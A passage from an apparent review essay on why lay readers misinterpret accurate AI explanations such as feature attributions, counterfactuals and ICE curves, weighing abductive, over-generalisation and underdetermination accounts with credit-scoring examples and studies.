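The preference can also affect later predictions. The review includes a 2020 study by Johnson, Merchant and Keil, in which people who preferred the narrower explanation then made predictions as if it were certain, even though it was only the better of two possibilities.

### The man in the lift

In everyday life, people usually have to think of the possible explanations themselves. Thorstad and Wolff (2016), in *What Causal Illusions Might Tell us about the Identification of Causes*, put 23 students in this position on their way to a laboratory. Three times, as the lift doors were closing, a man inside moved his hands and the doors opened again. He was working for the researchers, as was a second person, who was opening the doors by pressing the lift button outside. None of the students reported discovering the second person.

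In the laboratory, the students wrote down what they thought they had seen. One wrote that the man "kept causing the door to stay open on the wrong floor, like magic". Two coders judged, on average, that 87 per cent of the descriptions credited the man with opening the doors. This figure may be too high, because the questionnaire also asked whether the man had caused the doors to open, which could have suggested the idea. The coders also agreed only modestly after correcting for chance.

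The students also rated how far they had felt "for a moment" that the man was the cause, and how far they "ultimately" concluded that he was. Of the 22 whose answers the researchers analysed, 13 rated the momentary feeling higher than their conclusion and two rated it lower. Thorstad and Wolff suggest that people identify causes through a fast process, which relies on cues such as two events happening together, and a slower one, in which they consider how one event could have produced the other.

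Because the students were recalling their feelings, the researchers ran another experiment in which 60 adults turned a dial while watching animations. In one, a record started to turn just as a hand moved near it without touching it. The first time people saw an illusion like this, they tended to turn the dial towards "cause" about a second after the effect, and had moved it to "not a cause" by about 13 seconds. The pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers included later illusions, perhaps because people had become more careful.

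A third experiment gave 51 people either one second or ten seconds to answer. They judged the illusions to be causal 25 per cent of the time with one second and 18 per cent with ten. Hurried people made more errors but still usually rejected the illusions. The lift may have been more convincing because the real cause was out of sight. The students could doubt that a gesture opens doors and still have no better explanation.

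### Knowing how a zip works

Reflection helps only if people realise that they need it, and they often think they understand things better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
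2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of how devices work lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be because they confuse knowing what a device does, or how to use it, with knowing how its parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker probably wants to know how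 to connect a phone, not how short-range radio waves carry sound.

The illusion has held up well in later research. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Researchers are less sure why explaining lowers the ratings. The usual view is that people who try to explain how a zip works discover gaps in what they know about zips.

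Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by asking 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six devices, including the five they hadn't explained. People sometimes give lower ratings the second time regardless of what they do in between, so two further experiments included a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Explaining one thing again lowered people's ratings of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, for instance, people thought they knew less about how snow forms. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general, without showing them exactly what they have misunderstood.

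### What explaining does to learning

Trying to explain something can also teach people about it. Students often learn more from explaining a text than from reading it twice. In a 2010 experiment that Meyers and colleagues describe, Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo asked some people to explain why items might belong to a category, and others to describe the items carefully. The explainers were more likely to find the subtle rule that determined which items belonged. Explaining seems to help because it encourages people to look for what the cases have in common.

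The same search can mislead people when the cases do not all follow one rule. Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found in 2013 that asking learners to explain could make them over-generalise. A learner who wants to explain every case may settle on a rule that fits most of them and apply it to the exceptions too. Abduction can then lead to faulty induction, because the learner accepts a rule that would explain the cases she has seen and expects unseen cases to follow it. She may also stop looking for exceptions once she is satisfied with a rule.

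Explanations can also make events seem more likely than they are. Lombrozo cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people how probable it was that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. People rated a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland as more probable than a break for any reason. This can't be right, because a break for any reason includes a break following an invasion. The invasion made the break easier to explain, and people seem to have treated this as a reason to expect it. Derek Koehler found that thinking of possible explanations for an event can be enough to make people judge it more likely.

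It can be reasonable to consider how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach found in 2015 that people's judgements of explanatory quality help to predict how they change their probabilities when they learn something new. This shows that explanation influences people's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the influence is harmful. In Douven's simulations, giving extra probability to the best explanation sometimes helped. In Lombrozo's experiments, favouring an explanation with one cause was sensible until students had numbers that supported the alternative.

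### What people bring to an explanation

People also interpret an explanation in light of the question they have in mind. *Explanation and Abductive Inference* (Lombrozo, 2012) illustrates this with a reply attributed to the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, he said, "Because that's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than earning a living. Explanations usually address why one thing is true rather than another. The alternative is often unstated, so a listener can easily assume a different one from the speaker's.

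Suppose a woman's car won't start and a mechanic tells her, correctly, that the battery is flat. She may assume nothing else is wrong, because one fault is enough to explain the problem. She may rule out a failing alternator because it would also have dimmed the headlights, although she hasn't driven at night for weeks. If she turned on the radio just before the engine died, she may blame the radio. She may feel she now understands how her car starts, until someone asks her to describe it. The next time the car won't start, she may buy a new battery without having anyone test the old one.

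## The view that readers fill gaps by abduction

According to the abductive account, people misread accurate explanations because they try to make sense of them. When an explanation doesn't answer their question, they guess at something that would account for what it does show, and base their answer on that guess. Miller similarly describes the mental process of explaining any event as abductive inference that fills gaps.

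### From a bar to a belief

Suppose Alex, whose credit application scored 31, looks at his feature attribution and sees a downward bar for the number of loans he has held. He might reason like this:

1. He has a question: would his score rise if he had held more loans?
2. The chart doesn't answer it. It shows only that his number of loans counted against him, compared with an average applicant.
3. He supposes that he has had too few loans. If so, the downward bar would be a matter of course.
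4. He concludes that more loans would raise his score.

The third step follows Peirce's schema for abduction. The fourth is closer to deduction and is reasonable if the third is right. The bar is also accurate. Alex goes wrong only because having had too many loans would explain the bar equally well. The interviewed participant who said three factors had counted against Alex, "so their values were low", seems to have taken the third step.

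This account explains why accuracy does so little to prevent misreading. Alex could dismiss the bar as a mistake if he thought the chart was unreliable, but he trusts the chart, so he tries to explain the bar. He chooses a supposition because it fits the chart, and the fit then seems to him like confirmation.

Readers can also make suppositions about the explanation instead of the model. For example, the method behind a counterfactual explanation chooses factors that keep the change small, whether or not they mattered most. Someone who sees two factors in the explanation may wonder why those two appear, and suppose that the lender picked the factors that mattered most, because that would explain it.

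In Peirce's later theory, Alex would still have to test his idea. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, apply that theory to people who use AI systems. They describe a cycle in which something surprises people, who then build a story about it, try to fill the gaps that make the story implausible, and test the result. Even the explanation people prefer remains tentative. Alex could test his idea by entering a different number of loans, but a printed chart doesn't let him. Hoffman and colleagues similarly complain that most explanations in explainable AI concern a single output and don't help users explore when the system works well or badly.

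Alex may not have compared his supposition with any other, so the term "inference to the best explanation" may not fit what he did. Hoffman and colleagues point out that "best" implies at least two candidates, whereas Peirce also wrote of explanations that come to people "like a flash". They compare these flashes to the way experts recognise a situation and act without weighing alternatives. The abductive account therefore requires only that readers accept a supposition because it makes sense of what they see, whether or not they deliberate.

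### What readers suppose about a model

Jacovi and colleagues go into more detail about what readers are likely to guess. They argue that people understand AI behaviour with the same "folk concepts" they use for each other. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car was going too fast when a bump it could not detect threw it off the road. A full account of the crash has four parts.

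| Part | What it covers | In the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | How the software represents the world | The limit is 50 km/h, and the car should keep to it |
| Representation causes | Things that shaped this representation | The sign, the camera and the debris |
| External causes | Things that affected the outcome without affecting the representation | The bump |
| Contrast case | A similar event, real or imagined, in which a cause was different | Last week the camera was clean, and the car drove past at 20 km/h without crashing |

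We can tell the two kinds of cause apart by imagining what would have happened without each one. The software would have read the sign correctly if there had been no debris. Removing only the bump would have kept the car on the road, but the software would still have misread the sign.

Jacovi and colleagues claim that when an explanation leaves out one of these parts, readers may guess it, possibly wrongly. For example, if an accident report mentioned the debris but not the misreading, people might assume that the software had found no sign at all. They might then expect an alarm for missing signs to prevent the next crash, but it wouldn't, because the software did find a sign and misread it.

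Feature attributions leave gaps of this kind because they identify which parts of the input mattered, but usually not how the model represents them. In another of the paper's examples, a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the attribution highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the model treats the word as a nationality and expect "Indian" to have the same effect, while another may think it treats the word as a type of food and expect "fish" to have that effect. Both have read the attribution correctly, but they will make different predictions about the next review.

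Some methods leave the opposite gap, because they describe the representation without its causes. Suppose such a method shows that a model detected whiskers in a photograph of a cat. Most people would assume the cat's whiskers caused this, but the model may have been responding to blades of grass. It would then also detect whiskers in a photograph of a lawn.

These examples involve imagined readers. Jacovi and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they assume that people see an AI system as an actor that represents the world. Some evidence supports this assumption. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short driving scenes and asked them to explain what one of the vehicles did. The participants referred to mental states as readily for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Another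 382 people rated the explanations, and they tended to think an explanation was better the more it seemed to them to be about purpose.

The instructions may have contributed to this result. One version asked people to explain why the car acted as it did "to reach its goal". Another asked them to describe changes to the scene that would have made it act differently, which gave them less opportunity to mention purposes. A car that brakes for pedestrians also looks more like an agent than a program that returns a credit score does.

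However, people can infer a mind from much less than a moving car. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan and colleagues (2021) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived three types of explanation of an AI agent's actions. Two were in ordinary language, and the third consisted of unlabelled numbers from the agent's calculations. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which revisits the study, people with a background in AI associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. People without one thought that anything so hard to understand must come from an intelligent system.

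The abductive account predicts differences like this, because the supposition that makes the best sense of a row of numbers depends on what the reader already knows. But the studies of cars and numbers concern people's impressions of a system. To support the account fully, researchers would have to show that people use their suppositions to answer questions that an explanation leaves open.

### Nine people and three explanations

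Xuan and colleagues looked for this in the first stage of their interviews. They recruited nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. Each participant saw Alex's feature attribution, counterfactual explanation and ICE curves, one at a time, with two minutes to study each. After each one, the interviewer asked four questions to be answered from that explanation alone: which three factors had the biggest impact on Alex's score, whether a factor's current value had raised or lowered the score, whether the score would rise or fall if that factor increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50.

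After each answer, participants explained how they had reached it. None of the three explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions, so the researchers could see what people did when the information they needed was missing.

Participants generally understood what each explanation showed. For example, all nine ranked the factors correctly from the feature attribution. When an explanation could not answer the question, they rarely said so, and many instead based their answer on an assumption about how the explanation worked.

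| Explanation | Question it can't answer | Assumption | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Would the score rise or fall if a factor increased? | The sign and size of a contribution show what a change would do | 4 |
| Feature attribution | What could Alex change? | The direction of each bar shows which way to change the factor | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which factors had the biggest impact? | The factors in the smallest change are the most important | 7 |
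| Counterfactual | Did a factor raise or lower the score? | If a factor has to go up, its current value lowered the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Would the score rise or fall if a factor increased? | The effect continues in the same direction beyond the suggested change | 1 |
| ICE curves | Which factors had the biggest impact? | A steeper or more striking curve means a more important factor | 9 |
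| ICE curves | Did a factor raise or lower the score? | The position on the curve shows how much the factor contributed | 6 |

(All nine also took the ICE curves to apply to other applicants, as the second account, overgeneralisation, would predict.)

The assumptions are sensible guesses about how someone might have designed such a chart. A designer would naturally list the most important factors in a counterfactual explanation, and a lender who wanted to give advice might well point each bar in the direction the applicant should go. If either guess were right, the participants' answers would follow from it.

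*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) also found signs of this mistake with attributions. In its preliminary results, participants seemed to believe that explanations based on Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, showed them how to get a different outcome. When the researchers tested participants' ability to do so, only counterfactual explanations and transparent models improved it significantly. The researchers suggest that seeing which features are relevant makes people think they know enough to change the result.

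The interviews show that people make these mistakes, but nine participants are too few to show how common they are. There were seven combinations of explanation and unanswerable question, so the participants had 63 opportunities to make one of the assumptions in the table, and they did so in 34 of them. All nine ranked factors by their ICE curves, but only one assumed that the effect in a counterfactual would continue. Perhaps people find it easier to build a story from a steep curve than from a single target value. The abductive account allows for this difference, but it doesn't predict which gaps people will fill.

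The questions may have encouraged guessing. Someone who hears "Which three factors had the biggest impact?" while looking at a chart will probably assume that the chart contains the answer. Participants also gave their reasons only after answering. Some may have answered on a hunch and then thought of an assumption to justify it, in which case they were explaining their own answer rather than the chart.

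Xuan and colleagues call the explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software development. A leaky abstraction is a simplified tool that people can use correctly only if they know some of the details it hides. On this view, whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question someone uses it to answer. The ICE curve for Alex's payment rate is adequate if he wants to know whether paying on time would help. It is leaky if he wants to know how important his payment rate was, because he would need to know how the method produced the curve to realize that it doesn't show importance.

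### When district tops the chart

Filling a gap with the first idea that fits can lead to a false belief even when the idea is reasonable. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and an accurate feature attribution shows that her district counted against her more than anything else. She wonders why. One hypothesis, H1, is that the model uses district as a stand-in for ethnicity. Another, H2, is that it corrects for regional prices, because the same income buys less in an expensive area. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity only one row can be true.

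| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: stand-in for ethnicity | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| H2: correction for regional prices | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

This is the standard rule from the torn ligament example. Here the evidence is that district ranks first in her chart, and the posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after she sees that ranking.

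The chart is evidence for H1 because it raises H1's probability from 20 to 36 per cent. But it raises H2's probability by the same factor, 1.8, so H2 is still 1.5 times as probable as H1. If she thinks only of H1, and believes it because it would explain the chart, her belief has a 64 per cent chance of being false.

She could also become far too confident by comparing H1 only with the bottom row, which gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.05), or 78 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but she has considered too few hypotheses, which is a small version of van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem.

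Thinking of H2 would make her less confident in H1, but she shouldn't believe H2 instead, since its probability is only 54 per cent. Both hypotheses predict the chart equally well, so studying it for longer won't help her choose between them. She needs evidence on which their predictions differ, such as how the model treats two districts with the same prices but different ethnic populations. Suppose it treats them alike, which has a probability of 0.1 under H1, 0.9 under H2 and 0.5 under any other hypothesis. The probability of H1 then falls to about 6 per cent and that of H2 rises to 85 per cent.

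Until she has such evidence, 36 per cent is a good enough reason to suspect discrimination and ask the bank about it. Peirce thought this was all an abduction could justify. She would be mistaken to treat her suspicion as something the chart showed.

### From the model to the world

Readers may also draw conclusions about the real-world causes behind a model's data. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive clothes and an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, one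 explanation said that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to increase his salary. The group that read counterfactuals made significantly stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, but their expectations were not significantly higher than those of the group that knew only the prediction. The counterfactuals made people more willing to suggest buying an office plant, but don't seem to have convinced them that plants were a better sign of a high salary. The overall effect was fairly small, and there was no significant effect for an advanced degree or for working in the private or public sector, factors that people already thought could affect pay.

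This looks like abduction. A reader learns that a plant would change the system's prediction, and can explain this by supposing that plants help people earn more. But the prediction would also change if well-paid people simply tended to have offices with room for plants.

In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn gave some participants a note about correlation and causation. For those who read counterfactuals, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations don't identify causes. It lowered these participants' recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. It had no significant effect on people who hadn't read counterfactuals, so it didn't just make everyone more cautious. If readers had assumed a cause to make sense of the counterfactuals, the note should have had this effect, because it gave them correlation as an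 alternative explanation.

There is a simpler interpretation, however. People ordinarily begin causal claims with wording like "If Tom had owned an office plant", so readers may have taken the sentence as a causal claim without supposing anything further, then changed their minds when they read in the note that it wasn't one.

### Abduction or a wrong rule

The interviews are open to a similar doubt. Xuan and colleagues say that participants "confabulated" their assumptions, but don't claim that anyone reached them by abduction. One participant, looking at the ICE curves, said that Alex's payment rate had affected his score the most because it "has the steepest curve". The participant could have validly deduced this from a wrong rule they already believed, that the steepest curve belongs to the most important factor.

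Another participant said that if a factor has to increase in the counterfactual, "it must have contributed negatively to the result before". That sounds more like abduction, because it supposes an earlier cause for a present fact. But this participant, too, could have been applying a rule. People may have learned such rules from other charts, in which the biggest or steepest thing is usually the most important.

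Another difficulty is that abduction, in Peirce's schema, starts with a surprise, and these participants did not seem surprised. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, propose that people who get the wrong type of explanation for their question will be dissatisfied and may reject the whole system. They also suggest that people may draw on outside information when an explanation seems incomplete. In both cases, people sense that something is wrong or missing. Most of the interviewed participants gave no sign of this and answered as if they were reading from the chart. A defender of the abductive account can reply that the chart needs explaining even if nobody notices a gap in it. This is plausible, but it greatly loosens the idea of a surprising fact.

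Researchers could distinguish deduction from abduction by asking people what a steep curve means before showing them Alex's case. If the people who state the wrong rule in advance are the ones who later misread the curves, deduction is the better description. If people think of the rule only when they need it to answer a question, abduction is more likely.

Researchers could also suggest a rival explanation for why a counterfactual lists certain factors. For example, they could tell half the readers that lenders sometimes list the factors that are easiest to change. The listed factors could still be the most important ones. But readers who had inferred importance because it explained the list should become less sure, since they now have another explanation, while readers who were applying a fixed rule should be about as sure as before.

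The clearest test may be to use a factor that people already understand. Suppose an applicant has used 95 per cent of her available credit, and the chart shows that this counted against her. A reader who applies the rule that a downward bar means a value is too low will advise her to use more credit. A reader who looks for the best explanation of the bar will probably suppose that 95 per cent is too high and advise her to use less. Only the second reader gives good advice, although the chart supports neither answer. With an unfamiliar factor, such as the number of months since her last credit application, both readers might give the same wrong answer, and an interviewer could not tell from their answers alone how they had reached them.

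## The view that readers generalise too far

Another account is that people misread explanations because they make a hasty induction. They see one or a few cases explained and expect the model to treat other applicants the same way. They can make this mistake without a theory of why the model behaves as it does.

### One model, opposite effects

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants using only how many loans they have held and whether they usually pay on time. Everyone starts with 50 points. The model adds 4 points per loan for people who usually pay on time and subtracts 4 per loan for people who don't. Ben and Priya have each held five loans, but only Priya usually pays on time.

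| | Ben | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 | 70 |
| Score with a sixth loan | 26 | 74 |
| Bar for number of loans | −4 | +4 |
| Bar for payment record | −16 | +16 |

The bars come from a SHAP feature attribution, calculated on the assumption that half of all applicants pay on time and that, among both those who do and those who don't, half have held one loan and half have held five. This makes the average score 50. SHAP calculates Ben's bar for loans by averaging the effect of adding his five loans before and after his payment record. Added first, the loans leave the expected score at 50, because five loans help as many people as they hurt. Added after his payment record, they lower it from 38 to 30. The bar is therefore −4, the average of 0 and −8.

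Everything in Ben's explanation is true. But if he concludes that past loans lower people's scores, he is wrong about Priya and about everyone else who pays on time.

One case is sometimes enough for a good induction. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one sample of pure water can expect the next sample to boil at the same temperature, because she has good reason to think the samples are alike. Similarly, if the model subtracted 4 points per loan for everyone, Ben's ICE curve would have the same slope as Priya's and he could safely generalise from it.

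Ben still couldn't generalise from his bar. In a model like that, the bar is the effect of one loan multiplied by his number of loans minus the average. If the average were three, someone with five loans would have a bar of −8 and someone with one loan a bar of +8. Ben would also need to know that his model was of this simple kind, which neither the bar nor the curve shows.

### From Alex to the next applicant

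All nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed applied the trends in Alex's ICE curves to other applicants. They assumed the model responded to each factor the same way for everyone, but Alex's score came from a neural network, which need not do so.

The interviewers asked participants to predict a second applicant's score using only Alex's explanations, to see whether they would recognise that the explanations were specific to him. This may have encouraged them to generalise, since the only alternative was to say that the task was impossible. One participant's reaction later in the interview is harder to attribute to the question. When a chatbot showed this person a ranking of factors across all applicants, they couldn't see why it differed from the ranking for Alex and called it "very confusing", which implies that they expected the two rankings to match.

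### Sixteen loan requests

People can also generalise badly from many cases. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine being private lenders on a crowd-lending website. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

The researchers used SHAP to shade the table. Red cells showed facts that raised a borrower's predicted risk above a baseline of 32 per cent, and blue cells showed facts that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could view another 16 requests or enter an imaginary one to see what the model would predict.

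A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 worked alone online. Both groups repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the factors, and a 7 meant that they thought they also understood how the factors might interact.

| After this stage | Online, mean rating | Moderated, mean rating |
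|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (not included) |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works in general | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Six of the eight questions asked people to choose the right range for a borrower's predicted risk from five options, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Someone who guessed would get 1.9 right on average. The online group got 2.7 right and the moderated group 2.9, so both had learned a little about the model.

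Answering the questions did not lower people's ratings. In the online group, 67 per cent lowered their rating, but only after seeing their results. In the moderated group, 48 per cent had already lowered theirs after writing down how the model worked. Chromik and colleagues interpret this as the illusion of explanatory depth, which earlier researchers had found with zips and other devices. They suggest that people who know how a factor affected some borrowers come to feel they understand the predictions for all borrowers.

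The ratings alone don't establish this, because people can overrate their understanding without generalising from anything. The better evidence comes from six participants in moderated sessions, who thought aloud as they explored the table. One looked for "global heuristics that always apply". Another decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other factors, and then found a borrower who didn't fit. Some built rules from two facts, such as being self-employed and living in a rural area, and missed a third that also mattered. Some assumed that a factor's effect always ran in one direction, and when they found exceptions they judged the AI's behaviour illogical. All six realised that the factors interacted, but they often misjudged how much.

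The choice of cases may have made the participants' task harder. The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for the table, although the model was right 83 per cent of the time on the data set aside to test it. Even careful participants were therefore generalising from an unrepresentative sample.

### Generalising from similar cases

Generalising from explained cases can help people, so it would be a mistake to tell them never to do it. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's classifications, such as whether it would class a wine as high or low quality based on five facts about it. The participants first practised on ten cases and learned the model's answer to each. During practice, some saw no explanations, some saw how important each fact was, and some saw feature attributions that also showed which way each fact counted. They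 all then predicted the model's answers to new cases without explanations. Those who had practised with explanations generally did better, though the results varied somewhat between the three datasets.

Interviews with 20 students suggest that some ways of generalising are safer than others. Students who saw no explanations tended to pick out a few facts that seemed to matter in general and ignore the rest. One decided that acidity was unimportant largely because the previous wine had low pH and low quality. Some students who saw importance scores instead looked for earlier cases that resembled the new one on its most important facts. Among the online participants, whose strategies the researchers inferred from their answers, those who looked for similar cases tended to do better in two of the three datasets.

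For example, if Ben generalises only to other people who pay late, he will be right about all of them.

### Three similar digits

If people generalise readily from examples, they may also be easily persuaded by explanations that consist of examples. In *Considerations for Applying Logical Reasoning to Explain Neural Network Outputs* (2020), Cau, Spano and Tintarev distinguished inductive, abductive and deductive styles of explanation, and observed that researchers often default to the abductive style without intending to. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues compared the effects of the three styles.

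They asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and 665 others to say whether an online review was good, average or bad. Each person made one decision after seeing the AI's answer, with either no explanation or one of these:

| Style | For a digit | For a review | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | The three most similar digits in the training data | The three most similar reviews | The rule that connects the examples to the answer |
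| Abductive | A heatmap of the areas that influenced the answer | The review with influential words highlighted | Which of these features best account for the answer |
| Deductive | A sentence giving reasons for the answer | Ten important words for each rating, with their weights | Only whether to trust the stated reasons |

With digits, examples made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was confident or unsure. When it was confident, examples nearly quadrupled the odds of agreement compared with no explanation. This hurt accuracy when the AI was confident but wrong, cutting the odds that people identified the digit correctly to about an eighth of what they were with no explanation. With reviews, examples significantly increased agreement only when the AI was unsure.

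Cau and colleagues think the examples were persuasive because they all belonged to the category the AI had chosen. Suppose the AI mistakes an untidy 4 for a 9. The reader sees three 9s that resemble it but no 4s, though some 4s might resemble it just as closely. Like the loan officer who takes her files from the complaints desk, the reader has a sample skewed by how it was selected.

Abductive explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was confident and more likely to agree when it was unsure, for both digits and reviews. Designers would presumably want the opposite, and the researchers could not explain the result. They call the inductive style the most persuasive, and it was the only one that never reduced agreement. But when the AI was unsure, the abductive style increased agreement at least as much.

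The comparison between styles is also less secure than it might appear from the number of participants. The researchers used different digits for each style, and only two digits per style showed a confident AI making a mistake, so some of the apparent effect of the examples could be due to those particular digits.

Examples did not persuade people in every task. In a companion study, *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to decide whether to buy or sell stocks. The inductive explanation listed three past days with similar market indicators, and the abductive one was a shaded table modelled on Chromik and colleagues' design. When the AI was confident, people made the right decision 43 per cent of the time with inductive explanations, 52.5 per cent with abductive ones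 and 50.5 per cent with deductive ones. The researchers suggest that comparing rows of figures took too much effort, whereas people can see at a glance that two digits look alike.

These experiments give the over-generalisation account only indirect support. They measured whether people accepted an answer or made a good decision, not what they came to believe about the model. The participants also reasoned from examples to the case in front of them, while Ben reasons from his own case to everybody else's. We also can't tell from the labels how people reasoned. In Rawshan and colleagues' interviews, the students who saw feature attributions, which Cau and colleagues class as abductive, learned to add up the bars.

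### Errors about a single applicant

Over-generalisation explains well why people apply Alex's curves to other applicants or expect his ranking of factors to hold for everyone. It also explains some errors about Alex alone. For example, one participant generalised from one range of values to another by assuming that the effect in Alex's counterfactual explanation would continue if the factor changed further.

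But overgeneralisation doesn't explain why seven of the nine readers thought the factors in Alex's counterfactual had mattered most to his score. They inferred why he had scored 31 from a fact about how he could reach 50. By Peirce's distinction, this is a hypothesis rather than an induction, because they were not extending a pattern to new applicants or new values.

A defender of the account could reply that these readers were generalising from other charts they had seen. But then the readers would be over-generalising about explanations rather than about the model, and we would need evidence about those charts.

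Even applying Alex's curves to other applicants may not be purely inductive. The participants assumed that the model responded to each factor in the same way for everyone, which is a hypothesis about how the model works. If they already believed it, they could deduce from Alex's curves what would happen to the next applicant. The hypothesis is tempting because it is close to the truth, which is that the lender uses the same model for everyone. Ben's and Priya's scores also come from the same rule, but under that rule their loans affect their scores in opposite ways.

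Researchers could try to separate the two kinds of reasoning by showing people a second applicant whose curve slopes the other way. Readers who only generalised from Alex should give up the generalisation, just as someone who finds a black bean stops believing that every bean in the bag is white. Readers who are committed to the hypothesis may try to explain the exception instead. Some of Chromik and colleagues' participants seem to have done this when they decided the AI was illogical.

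## The view that the explanations leave the question open

Another account puts the fault in the explanation, whereas the accounts based on abduction and over-generalisation put it in the reader's reasoning. If an explanation fits two opposite answers to a question equally well, nobody can settle the question from that explanation alone, however carefully they reason. The strongest support for this view comes from mathematical results about feature attributions.

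### What the bars add up to

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods that have two properties. SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. The first property is completeness. Like Alex's six bars, the attributions add up to the gap between this case and the baseline:

sum of attributions = output for this case − average output over the baseline

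The second property is linearity. It applies when the features don't interact, so that the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In such a model, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the number:

attribution of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

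Both properties sound desirable, since people want the bars to account for the whole score. But the last formula contains only the model's response to the applicant's own value and an average of its responses to other people's values. It doesn't show how the model would respond to values slightly above or below hers, which she needs to know if she is thinking of changing something.

### Seven credit cards

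Suppose a lender scores applicants only by how many credit cards they hold, and an applicant with seven cards wants to know whether to open another or close one. Here are two models the lender might be using:

| Cards held | 5 or fewer | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 8 | 1 | −6 |
| Model B | 9 | −4 | 1 | 6 |

The baseline is a group of past applicants who all held five cards or fewer, so both models give it an average score of 9. Both give this applicant a score of 1, so her attribution is 1 − 9 = −8, which is accurate for both models. But an eighth card would lower her score to −6 under Model A and raise it to 6 under Model B.

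She can infer from the −8 that at least one number of cards in the comparison group scores better than seven, because the group's average is higher than her score. But she can't tell from it whether to move up or down by one.

Conversely, two models can behave alike near the applicant but give her opposite attributions. Suppose Model C matches Model A for anyone with six or more cards but gives −5 to everyone with five or fewer. Her attribution is now 1 − (−5) = +6, although one more card would hurt her exactly as much as under Model A.

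An attribution of zero also doesn't mean that a feature makes no difference. If a model gave people with seven cards the average score, the attribution would be zero, however sharply the score changed at eight. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which professional researchers also took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

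### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's problem as a hypothesis test. The reader has two hypotheses, for example that one more card would raise the score and that it would lower it. She sees the attributions and chooses between the hypotheses by any rule she likes, including one that involves tossing a coin.

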